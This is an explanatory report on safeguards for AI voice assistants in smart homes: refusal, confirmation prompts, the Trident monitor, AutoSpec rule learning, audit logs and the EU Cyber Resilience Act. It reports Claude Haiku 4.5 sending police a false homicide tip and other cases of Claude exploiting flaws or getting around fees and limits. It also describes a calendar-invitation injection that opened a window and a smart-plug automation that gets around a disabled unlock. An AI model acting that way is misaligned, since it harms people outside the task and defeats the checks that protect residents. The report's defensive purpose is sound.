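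The November updates added another way to unlock doors. Alexander (2026) announced keyless entry in *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home*, and Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers, and Nest camera fixes* that some locks could now work with a key stored in Google Wallet. Gemini for Home therefore probably still refused to unlock doors by voice in late 2026, but Google's announcements don't settle the question.

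In 2025, Amazon's Alexa could unlock a door by voice if the owner had turned this on, and it asked for a spoken PIN. Apple's Siri required an authenticated device, such as an unlocked iPhone. Either company may have changed its policy since.

| Assistant | Date | Unlocking by voice | Other ways to unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | November 2024 to April 2026 | no | tap in the Google Home app |
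| Google Assistant | 2025 | yes, with a PIN on many locks | tap in the Google Home app |
| Gemini for Home | June 2026 | no, according to Nuki | tap in the Google Home app |
| Alexa | 2025 | yes, with a PIN | tap in the Alexa app |
| Siri | 2025 | yes, with an authenticated device | tap in Apple's Home app |

Locking is usually less restricted than unlocking. Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* suggests the command "lock all the doors", but Nuki's customers can't use it, possibly because some locks require a PIN to lock as well as unlock. The lock maker Wyze describes its Google Home PIN as a safeguard against unintended locking and unlocking.

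### What refusal costs

Refusal is the easiest policy to guarantee in code because no request can succeed, whoever is speaking and even if a hidden instruction has misled the model. The Gemini app's link to Google Home still provides a convenient way to open the door, which Rule A permits even at 23:00 because an adult does the unlocking.

However, people who lose a useful function look for ways around the restriction. In the thread *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, Joe told other Wyze customers that Gemini had ended PIN-protected unlocking from the car. Someone replied with the suggestion of an automation that unlocks the door whenever a spare smart plug, with nothing connected to it, turns on. The driver could then unlock the door by asking Google to turn on the plug.

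This is much less safe than the PIN it replaces. Anyone whose voice reaches the assistant could open the door with an ordinary "turn on" command, and so could an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation. The command might also work from a locked phone. Droid Life's *Now Everyone Can Control Smart Home Devices With Gemini App* reported in June 2025 that the app could control "non-sensitive" devices from the lock screen, and a plug may well count as non-sensitive.

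According to Google's August page, a home that switches to Gemini for Home can't return to the older Google Assistant.

Refusal can also leave a routine half finished. When the Gemini app runs a routine, it skips any action it doesn't support. If a "leaving home" routine turned off the lights but skipped arming the alarm, the family might not notice until they got back. The assistant should tell the user about any step it skipped.

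### Restricting device types or consequences

Google's 2024 list restricts devices by type. This kind of rule is easy to check because the gate only has to look up the type of device in each call. But a device's type does not reliably indicate the harm it can do.

An open ground-floor window lets a burglar in just as an unlocked door does, and people inside the house may be less likely to notice it. Google's list named doors but not windows, and the app was allowed to control curtains, blinds and shutters. If a smart-home platform treats a motorised window as a window covering, a restriction on doors and locks does not apply to it. The attack through a calendar invitation has already made Gemini open a window.

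An oven that comes on in an empty house with a tea towel on top could do more damage than an unlocked door. In March 2026, Google suggested that people ask Gemini for Home to "preheat the smart oven to 350°".

A rule about consequences instead asks what the action could lead to:

| Action | Rule that blocks locks and doors | Rule that protects ways into the house |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the front door | deny | allow |
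| Unlock the front door | deny | ask |
| Open a ground-floor window | allow | ask |
| Open a window on the fourth floor | allow | allow, though a family with a toddler may want another rule |
| Turn on a plug that triggers an unlock | allow | ask, if the gate can trace the automation |
| Turn on a plug with a lamp | allow | allow |

Google already makes some distinctions of this kind. Since January 2026, its automations have been able to arm a security system but not disarm it. Cameras were on the 2024 list, but by June 2026 subscribers to the most expensive plan could ask Gemini for Home what a camera was showing. The person who manages the home can limit searches of past video to recognised voices. Viewing a camera's video mainly affects privacy, whereas turning the camera off could help a burglar, so a single rule for both would be too crude.

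Software can't observe a consequence before it happens, and asking a language model to predict it would rely on the judgement that the gate is meant to avoid. It is safer for people to work out the consequences in advance and store the result as a list that code can check.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a method for doing this, which they adapted from safety engineering for aircraft and cars. It starts with the people a system affects and what they value, then identifies the losses they could suffer, the system behaviour that could cause each loss, and a requirement that would prevent it. In the example household, it might go like this:

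1. The residents value the safety of their home.
2. A possible loss is a burglary.
3. The assistant could contribute by opening any way in while nobody is watching it.
4. The assistant must therefore get an adult's approval before opening any way in.

An adult would then label the front door, the garage and the ground-floor windows as ways in. The gate would also follow each automation from its trigger to its effects, so that it could treat the spare plug as a way in too. This works only for automations that the hub can read. The automation suggested to Joe would be stored in Wyze's app, so an adult would have to label that plug by hand.

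Doshi and colleagues checked a model of their example system, an agent that manages a calendar, with software that searches every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The software found no violations once their rules were in place, but this kind of search can't reveal a loss that nobody thought of.

### What a sound confirmation needs

A confirmation should meet five requirements:

- It names the exact action and device.
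- It arrives through a channel that the model can't operate.
- It comes from a known person.
- It expires.
- It works only once.

An adult who approves a request to unlock a door should know what the lock will do. *Google Home now works better with a wider range of smart locks* (Kerns, 2026) describes locks that have both a bolt and a latch, some of which can control the two separately. On those locks, "unlock the front door" might mean drawing back the bolt while the latch keeps the door shut, or releasing both so that a push opens it.

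Keverenge reports that Gemini can now prompt the user to specify a device when several match. This makes the model more likely to pick the right door, but it isn't a confirmation, because the answer goes back to the model.

*Trident* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, shows how to meet most of the other requirements. Its monitor fixes the details of a call before it asks for approval, so the model can't change them afterwards. The user sees every argument, with any text from an untrusted source quoted and labelled. Approval permits that call once, and the monitor checks the fixed rules again before running it. For the front door, a request in this style might be:

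```
REQUEST 418, 18:30
Unlock: front door, bolt only. The latch stays shut.
Asked from: hallway hub. Voice not recognised.
Words heard: "let Sam in"
Lapses at 18:32.          [Decline]   [Unlock once]
```

Ordinary code has to fill in this message, because a misled model could describe the unlock as something harmless, such as a request to turn on the porch light.

The table compares four ways of asking against the five requirements:

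| Requirement | Spoken "yes" | Spoken PIN | Tap in a lock app | Phone prompt like the one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action and device | only if code reads out the request | only if code reads out the request | yes, the resident chooses the lock | yes |
| Channel the model can't operate | no, if the model interprets the reply | only if separate code checks the PIN | yes, unless the model can press buttons on the phone | yes, with the same exception |
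| Known person | no, unless the hub recognises the voice | no, only someone who knows the PIN | whoever can use the phone | whoever can use the phone |
| Expiry | only if code adds a time limit | only if code adds a time limit | not needed, since the tap unlocks the door directly | yes |
| Single use | only if code links it to one call | the approval can be, but the PIN stays valid | yes | yes |

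A spoken "yes" is the most clearly inadequate safeguard, because it can come from a child, a guest or a television. If the microphone passes speech straight to the model, the model also determines whether "yeah, hang on" means yes.

A spoken PIN protects better against accidental unlocking. Speech from a television is unlikely to include the right four digits, and someone guessing at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success in three attempts. But according to Wyze, anyone who knows the PIN can unlock the door through a Google Home device. Guests may overhear the PIN, and a twelve-year-old in the household will probably learn it within a week.

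If a language model receives the resident's speech as text, it also receives any spoken PIN. A misled model could then include the correct PIN in a later request that nobody made. The hub should therefore pass the PIN to separate code and delete it from the text before the model receives it.

Tapping to unlock in a lock app avoids most of these problems, but its security depends on who is holding the phone. Google explained in July 2026 that some locks require a passcode in the Home app, and that "one-tap unlock" saves the passcode on a particular phone so the user doesn't have to enter it each time. An adult who turns this on shouldn't hand that phone to the twelve-year-old to play games. For Rule C, the household could require a fingerprint or face check with each approval.

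### When to ask

Doshi and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four tiers. In their example, the agent moves a meeting that clashes with a medical appointment and accidentally reveals the reason to coworkers.

| Tier | Meaning | Calendar example | Household example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | always deny | sending private details to people who aren't invited | unlocking the front door at 23:00 |
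| Mustlist | require a certain action | telling everyone invited when a meeting moves | locking the door again after a visitor comes in |
| Allowlist | run without asking | the first email about a change | a guest turning on a light |
| Confirmation | ask the user | including private information in an email | unlocking the front door at noon |

The tiers reduce the number of questions because the assistant carries out safe actions without asking and never asks a tired adult to approve a forbidden one. The mustlist example still needs a lock that relocks itself, because a gate can only refuse calls.

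A household can't list every possible action, so it also needs a rule for the ones it leaves out. *Trident* provides one by checking each call against two main sets of rules. An administrator writes the "root policy", which applies to every task. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a language model writes a narrower policy for the current task, based on the user's request. Code checks that the narrower policy stays within the root policy.

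A call that breaks the root policy is refused without a question. If a call passes the root policy but isn't covered by the task policy, the monitor normally asks the user. The four household rules could serve as the root policy. Suppose that at 23:15 an adult says, "Read me tomorrow's appointments and make it a bit warmer," and an invitation contains hidden instructions:

| Proposed call | Household rules | Task policy | Result |
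|---|---|---|---|
| Set the heating to 22 °C | passes Rule B | covers it | runs |
| Open the kitchen window | no rule applies | doesn't cover it | asks |
| Unlock the front door | breaks Rule A | not relevant | denied without asking |

The kitchen window is the most useful case because the household has no rule about windows, but the gate would still require confirmation, since opening one is unrelated to appointments or heating. The task policy depends on how a model interprets the request, so it may sometimes be too broad or too narrow. Even then, it can't allow anything that Rules A to D forbid.

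As an exception, *Trident* approves a call on the user's behalf when every input to the call comes from a trusted source. A household should be careful about copying this exception. The call to open the kitchen window might contain only the name of a window from the household's own device list, which would probably count as trusted.

*Trident* can take this risk because the model that chooses its actions never reads untrusted text. A separate model with no access to tools reads the calendar and returns answers from a fixed range, such as yes or no. The monitor limits how much information these answers can carry. Most home assistants use one model for everything, so they should ask about the window even if the call looks harmless.

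On a benchmark where the agent had to read untrusted text to do its work, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded with a person in the loop. However, the researchers granted every approval request in their comparison of defences, so the results don't show whether real users would notice a bad request. The models also ran on cloud services, and the smallest had 31 billion parameters, more than most home hubs can run.

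### Ten household actions

To decide which tier an action belongs in, it helps to ask how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo that harm. Harm can be permanent even when the action is easy to reverse. Someone can relock a door in a second, but that won't bring back a laptop stolen while the door was unlocked.

The table sorts ten actions roughly from least to most serious. The choices are a starting point for the example household, and another home might choose differently.

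| Action | Can the harm be undone? | Worst likely result | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | yes, at once | annoyance | allow |
| Set the heating to 21 °C | yes, within hours | a small cost | allow for residents |
| Start the robot vacuum | mostly | a baby wakes up | allow, except at set times |
| Lock the front door | usually | someone without a key is shut out | allow for residents, and announce it |
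| Raise the blinds | not if someone has looked in | loss of privacy | allow by day if someone is home, otherwise ask |
| Turn off the heating in January | not if a pipe bursts | water damage | ask |
| Preheat the oven | not if there is a fire | fire | ask, and deny if nobody is home |
| Open a ground-floor window | not after a burglary | burglary | ask |
| Unlock the front door | not after a burglary | burglary or violence | ask by day, deny at night |
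| Switch off a carbon monoxide alarm | no | death | deny |

Several defaults depend on whether anyone is home, and the hub may get that wrong. If it can't tell, it should treat the house as empty for the oven and the blinds.

### Do people read what they approve?

The usual objection to confirmation is that people stop reading the prompts. Doshi and colleagues warn that too many notifications lead to habituation and "security fatigue", and *Trident* also aims to interrupt the user rarely. Neither paper measured how often people approve something they should have refused.

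Figures from coding agents give some idea of the problem with confirmation prompts. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts. The company used this figure to argue for letting a classifier approve some actions automatically.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an adult in the example household gets two genuine requests a day to unlock the door, or 730 a year, and one request during the year that would let in a burglar. An adult who reads every request and declines only the harmful one approves 99.9% of them, which is almost the same as the 100% approved by an adult who reads none and lets the burglar in.

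A better test would measure how often people decline requests that they should decline. To try this on a small scale at home, one adult could trigger a request to open the garage while the other is at work and expecting nobody, and see whether the other declines. The gate should treat the request as a drill and keep the garage shut even if the other adult approves it.

The main reply to the objection is that an assistant should ask less often and save its questions for actions that matter. In 2025, Anthropic reported that restricting which files and network connections Claude Code could reach had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Under Rule B, code similarly keeps the heating target between 16 and 23 °C, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about each change.

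The evidence that people then read the remaining prompts more carefully is weaker. Anthropic's figure is a count of prompts, so it doesn't show whether people made fewer mistakes. An adult who gets two prompts a day probably reads each one more carefully than an adult who gets forty, but a family whose only prompts are genuine requests to let Sam in could still learn to tap "unlock" automatically.

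The household can take some other precautions:

- **Limit repeats.** *Trident* asks again if the agent proposes the same call again. A misled model could use this to send requests until an adult gives in. After a refusal, the gate should block further requests for that door until a resident starts a new one.
- **Avoid standing permission for doors.** *Trident* lets a user ask for a rule that covers the rest of a task, such as further payments to one company. This would save questions about the heating on a cold evening, but "always allow" would defeat Rule C.
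- **Make door requests look different.** If a door request uses the same grey box as a question about the vacuum, people may answer both out of habit.

None of these methods can guarantee that an adult is paying attention when approving an action. Rule A doesn't depend on attention, because no adult can approve an unlock at 23:00. The actions where a mistake would do the most harm therefore belong on the blocklist.

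### When asking fails

When nobody answers a confirmation request, the safest default depends on the action, as with the fall alert. For heating, it may also depend on whether the request is to turn it on or off. If nobody confirms a request to turn it off in January, leaving it on wastes some money but protects the pipes.

The gate should also notify the person waiting when nobody has approved the request. If Sam is on the doorstep and neither adult responds, the hub can announce this. Otherwise, the twelve-year-old may keep asking while Sam waits outside.

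A resident may also be unable to use a phone. ElPell wanted to open the garage while riding a bicycle, and another person in the same thread wanted to do it from a motorcycle. A digital key in a phone or watch may suit such riders, since it works at the door and doesn't involve a language model. For a resident who can't walk to the door or hold a phone, unlocking by voice may be the main reason to own a smart lock, and refusing every voice request would take away that person's independence.

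A better solution for that resident is a large wireless button on a wheelchair or beside the bed. The assistant would propose the unlock, and the resident would press the button to confirm it. The model couldn't confirm the unlock itself unless the household also gave it a software version of the button. Rule C would need a small change, because it currently accepts confirmation only from an adult's phone.

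Households often don't need the assistant to let in expected visitors. The Google Home app can create a guest passcode that works only on a schedule. If Sam visits every Tuesday at noon, a passcode for Tuesday afternoons lets Sam in without a weekly request to the assistant, and the lock checks the time. The household has to set the schedule, because a guest passcode without one always works.

Emergencies are the hardest case. If an adult alone in the house falls at 2:00 and calls an ambulance, Rule A prevents the assistant from unlocking the door. An exception for emergencies would be easy to abuse.

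The household should arrange another way in before it needs one. A neighbour could keep a key, or the adults could create an emergency passcode and give it to a relative who can read it out to the ambulance crew. Neither option relies on the assistant or weakens Rule A. But the person with the key may be away, so it is better to have two.

A front door that needs a key on the inside could trap people in the house during a fire, so the family should replace the lock before connecting the door to any assistant.

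## Logs, rule testing and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Gates, PINs and confirmation prompts work before a device acts. Some forbidden actions will still get through, for example because an automation bypasses the gate or an adult taps "confirm" without reading. To find out about them, the household needs an audit log, which records who asked for what, which function the model called, whether the gate allowed it and what the device did.

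### A complete entry for one refusal

Suppose an adult in the example household says "let Sam in" at 23:15, and the gate refuses under Rule A. A complete entry might be:

```
ENTRY 0093      2026-12-04 23:15:08, clock synced at 23:02
Speaker:        adult 1 (voice match), hallway hub
Request:        "let Sam in"
Outside text:   none read in this session
Tool call:      lock.unlock, lock.front_door
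Rules:          version 7, approved 2026-11-20
Decision:       DENY, Rule A (22:00 to 06:00)
Confirmation:   not requested, because Rule A has no exceptions
Sent to lock:   nothing
Lock reports:   locked at 23:15:07, locked at 23:15:10
Previous entry: 0092, fingerprint 7c1e...
```

Without the rule version, this refusal would look like a fault if the adults later changed Rule A to start at 23:30. The line about outside text would help them recognise an attack like the calendar invitation, where an innocent request was followed by an unrelated tool call.

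The log takes the speaker and the words from the hub's speech software, the tool call and the decision on it from the gate, and the lock's state from the lock itself. None of it comes from the model's replies, because a log based on them would repeat mistakes such as the false report in Hewitt's tests that a security system was armed.

The gate's record isn't enough either, because it covers only the commands that pass through the gate. The household should compare it with the lock's record:

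| Gate's record | Lock's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| unlock sent at 18:31 | unlocked at 18:31 | a normal visit |
| unlock sent at 18:31 | no change | a jam, a flat battery or a lost connection |
| nothing | unlocked at 23:00 by a command from the hub | an automation or app went around the gate |
| nothing | unlocked at 23:00 by hand | a resident used the key or the inside handle |

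Ordinary code can make this comparison within seconds and alert an adult to the third case.

The assistant must have no tool for editing the log. The fingerprint in the last line is a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes or deletes an old entry, the next entry's fingerprint no longer matches. An administrator could still recalculate all the fingerprints, but the other adult would notice if their phone keeps a copy of the latest one.

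Letting the model read the log is also risky. If an adult asks, "What happened last night?", the model receives every request in the log, including anything a stranger shouted through the letterbox. The gate should treat those words as outside text.

### What Home Assistant records

Home Assistant spreads this information over several records. These are its long-standing defaults:

| Record | Contents | How long it lasts |
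|---|---|---|
| History and logbook | changes in device state, with the user or automation behind them if known | 10 days |
| Traces of automations and scripts | each step of a run, and which conditions held | the last 5 runs of each |
| Assist's debugging view | the words, the tool calls and the reply | a few recent requests, until a restart |

An owner can lengthen the first two. Home Assistant connects events by giving each one a context, which contains an identifier, the account responsible (if any) and the identifier of the event that triggered it.

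These links can connect an unlock to an automation, but not to the spoken request that made the model write that automation. A request through a voice satellite may have no account attached, in which case the log doesn't show who spoke. Home Assistant also treats a command as the cause of a state change only if the change happens within five seconds, so a slow lock's change can appear in the log without a cause.

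Records of refused requests are easily lost. If the household uses the script that opens the door only in the daytime, a request at 23:15 leaves a trace of the script but no change in the lock's history. Five more requests displace that trace, so a misled model that keeps trying erases the evidence of its first attempt. The script should therefore write to a separate log each time it refuses a request.

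### A false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

A log is useful only if a person or program reads it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

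The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | the model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police found it in their records only after Anthropic's call, and described the delay as "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic grouped this case with others in which Claude had exploited a software flaw, got around a fee or access token, or used link shorteners to avoid a limit. Anthropic judged that all of them had minimal real-world impact. It also switched off internet access for its internal evaluations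 until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, where the evidence had been for more than two months. An earlier case went unnoticed for even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, discovered in August, that contained an incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

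Home Assistant keeps records for 10 days by default, so if a household took 72 days to look, the record would have been deleted two months earlier. The household could keep records for longer or check them sooner. Checking sooner is better, because an adult who learns of an unexplained unlock within a minute can still respond.

### After a forbidden action has run

When the gate denies a call, the device doesn't move and there is nothing to repair. If a forbidden action does run, the system should alert an adult, restore the earlier state where possible, suspend the tool that caused the problem and help the adults revise the rule. How much of this is worth doing depends on the device. Suppose an automation that the model wrote switches on the hall lamp or unlocks the front door at 23:00, and nobody notices until midnight:

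| Step | Hall lamp | Front door |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | a line in a weekly summary | an immediate alarm on both adults' phones |
| Restore | code turns the lamp off | code locks the door if a sensor shows it is shut, and an adult checks the house |
| Suspend | nothing, unless it happens again | the automation, and every tool that can unlock a door |
| Revise | probably nothing | the assistant loses the tool for creating automations |
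| Harm that remains | a little wasted electricity | whatever happened during the hour |

If the assistant unlocks a door when it shouldn't, relocking the door doesn't fully correct the mistake, as turning off a lamp would. Someone may have come in and may still be inside, and the lock's record can't rule that out. A burglar needs only a few minutes, so a nightly report would come too late, and the alarm has to come from code that checks the lock continuously.

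Restoring the earlier state is sometimes wrong. If a resident leaves the door unlocked at 23:00 while taking out the bins and the model locks it, undoing the mistake would mean unlocking a door at night, which Rule A forbids. Code should therefore restore a state only if the rules allow it. In this case, the assistant could instead tell the adult inside that someone may be locked out.

The suspension should cover unlocking but not locking, and only an adult should be able to lift it. Before the adults approve a revised rule, the system can replay old log entries through it, as Yu and colleagues did with recorded conversations, and list the past requests that the rule would have refused. This requires logging allowed calls as well as refused ones.

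### AutoSpec: learning better rules from labelled traces

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, automated the revision step. Their system starts with rules written by experts and a set of traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It also has a library of 16 to 24 yes-or-no conditions for each field, such as whether a robot is carrying liquid. It then repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current rules on the traces and collects the mistakes, which are unsafe traces that the rules missed and safe ones that they flagged.
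2. A logic program looks for the simplest combination of conditions that holds in the missed traces but not in the wrongly flagged ones.
3. The system turns this into possible edits. It can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule.
4. It keeps the best edit if the score improves and otherwise stops.

In a home, a rule might evolve like this:

```
Start:      flag if a switch turns on while nobody is home
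Exception:  ... unless the switch is on the list of lights
New rule:   also flag if the oven turns on while nobody is home
```

The exception would come from false alarms about lamps on timers, and the new rule from an oven that the first version missed.

The researchers used 291 traces, of which 191 came from agents that run code and 100 from simulated household robots doing tasks such as fetching a laptop. These are the robot results:

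| Method | Unsafe traces missed (of 52) | False alarms (of 48) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules | 35 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Language model shown ten labelled examples | 4 | 9 | 0.88 |
| AutoSpec without the logic program | 26 | 0 | 0.67 |
| AutoSpec | 3 | 4 | 0.93 |

The experts' rules for code had the opposite fault, with 31 false alarms and one miss. AutoSpec reduced these to two false alarms and no misses. Learning the robot rules took about 12 seconds on a laptop, so a home hub could probably do it overnight.

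The paper describes these as results on traces that AutoSpec hadn't learned from. But the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe traces in the data, which suggests that they include the ones used for learning. A separate test on new robot tasks is a better guide. AutoSpec missed one in nine unsafe traces in that test, and one in five of its alarms was false, for an F1 of 0.84.

Ma and colleagues suggest using people's approvals and rejections of tool calls as labels, which could weaken a household's rules. If the adults approve 300 daytime unlocks in a row, each one looks like a safe action that Rule C stopped unnecessarily, and the obvious edit is a daytime exception. But the system can't detect whether the adults read those requests. It should submit every edit to them, as with any other rule change, and mark the ones that loosen a rule.

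A single family will also have few unsafe traces for AutoSpec to learn from. AutoSpec can only combine conditions that a programmer has provided, so it could not produce Rule D without a condition for "the speaker is a guest".

### Simulated residents

A household can test its rules on a simulated family to look for dangerous situations before they happen. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) did this for one room with seven devices, including a heater, a window and an air conditioner. The outdoor temperature and humidity data came from a weather station in Natick and covered 2018 to 2023.

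Every 30 minutes of simulated time, a language model received the time, the conditions in the room and the state of each device, and chose new settings as a resident might. Every minute, a program checked ten rules. One forbade running the heater and the air conditioner together, and another required a closed window when everyone was out. The measure for each rule was:

```
violation rate = checks that found a violation / all checks
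```

Without a simulated resident, only four of the ten rules were broken. Three set limits on temperature and humidity, and the fourth required the heater to come on in the cold. When a language model made the resident's choices, violations of all ten rules became more common. The rules on the temperature range, the humidity range and the window were the most vulnerable. The room without a resident had more violations in cold weather, while the simulated residents caused more in hot weather, with another peak in January. A test during one mild week could therefore miss most of the problems.

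Li, Ban and colleagues take the increase as evidence that the models reproduce the unpredictability of real people. That doesn't follow, because random settings would probably break more rules too, and the study has no such comparison and no data from real residents. Some violations may also come from confusion, since the worked example given to the models describes a room at 0 °C as "already at the low Threshold of 16°C". The three models, Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B, are several generations old.

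The method can still find gaps in the rules, because a dangerous state matters whoever caused it. In the example household, a simulated resident might leave for work on a January morning with the window open and the heating at 23 °C. Rules A to D permit this, since Rule B limits only the target temperature. An adult would have to decide whether to add a rule. Simulation could also supply AutoSpec with the unsafe traces that a family lacks, but people would have to label them, because labels generated from the existing rules would teach AutoSpec only what those rules already contained.

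### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

A household can choose its rules and what to log, but manufacturers determine what a lock or hub can record. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected products sold in the EU, whether they process data on the device or remotely.

Annex III of the Act lists smart door locks and "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as class I important products. The manufacturer of an ordinary product, such as a connected coffee machine, can certify compliance itself, as CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains. The manufacturer of a class I product can do so only if it follows recognised standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise, an outside body has to assess the product.

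Some on-device assistants may fall outside class I. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines the assistants in that class as products that "communicate on the public Internet", as quoted by Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. An assistant that never goes online might therefore count as an ordinary product. Free and open-source software is outside the Act if its maker doesn't earn money from it, and so is an assistant that a family builds for itself. A company that sells a hub running the same software has to comply.

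Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act requires a product to provide security information by "recording and monitoring relevant internal activity", including access to functions and changes to them, if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the requirement applies. The user must be able to opt out. An unlock command is access to a function, so a smart lock should probably record it. But the Act doesn't require a record of the spoken request, the model's tool call or the rule behind a decision, so a lock could comply without logging why the door opened. The Act also sets no minimum time for keeping records.

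Manufacturers also have to report two kinds of event to the authorities. The deadlines for the first two steps run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the event:

| Step | Vulnerability that an attacker is exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | one month after the fuller notification |

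An attack through calendar invitations would probably qualify as the first kind, but a door unlocking because of a film would not, since no attacker is involved. The deadlines also don't speed up detection. If an on-device assistant keeps its logs in the home, the manufacturer may never learn of an attack unless a resident reports it.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. The security requirements, including logging, apply from 11 December 2027. Products sold before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. An EU regulation on health data amended the Act in 2025 without moving these dates. The Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text of the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft package of changes to EU digital law, doesn't list the Act among the laws it would amend.

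The Act leaves open who may use the opt-out when a lock has one owner's account but several users. If the administrator opts out, other residents also lose the record that could show them who came in.

### Logs as surveillance

A log detailed enough to explain every unlock also records the family's daily life, including when the twelve-year-old gets home, how often Sam visits and who was awake at 3:00. Keeping the log on the hub doesn't protect it from the people in the house, who may have the most interest in reading it. A controlling partner could use it to question someone about every evening out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is of limited help because it doesn't apply to purely household activities.

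Having no log isn't clearly safer for that person. If a former partner's phone still counts as an adult's phone under Rule C, the log may be the only proof that it approved an unlock. The household can keep that proof without recording everything:

| Event | What to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | nothing | – |
| Heating | the new target and the time | one week |
| Doors, including refusals | the full entry, but the spoken words for only one week | 30 days |
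| Changes to rules, phones or voice samples | the full entry | as long as the system is in use |

Keeping the log for thirty days means that a family that discovers a burglary after a three-week holiday can still check the records for the whole trip. A longer period would make up for nobody checking the log regularly, but automatically comparing the gate's records with the lock's also does this, without anyone having to read about other people's movements.

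Each resident should be able to read their own log entries, and the system should notify both adults whenever someone opens anyone else's. This makes casual snooping visible, although a determined administrator could still copy the hub's storage. Guests and the twelve-year-old should know that the system records use of the front door, and the twelve-year-old may reasonably ask for the same notice when a parent looks at the log.
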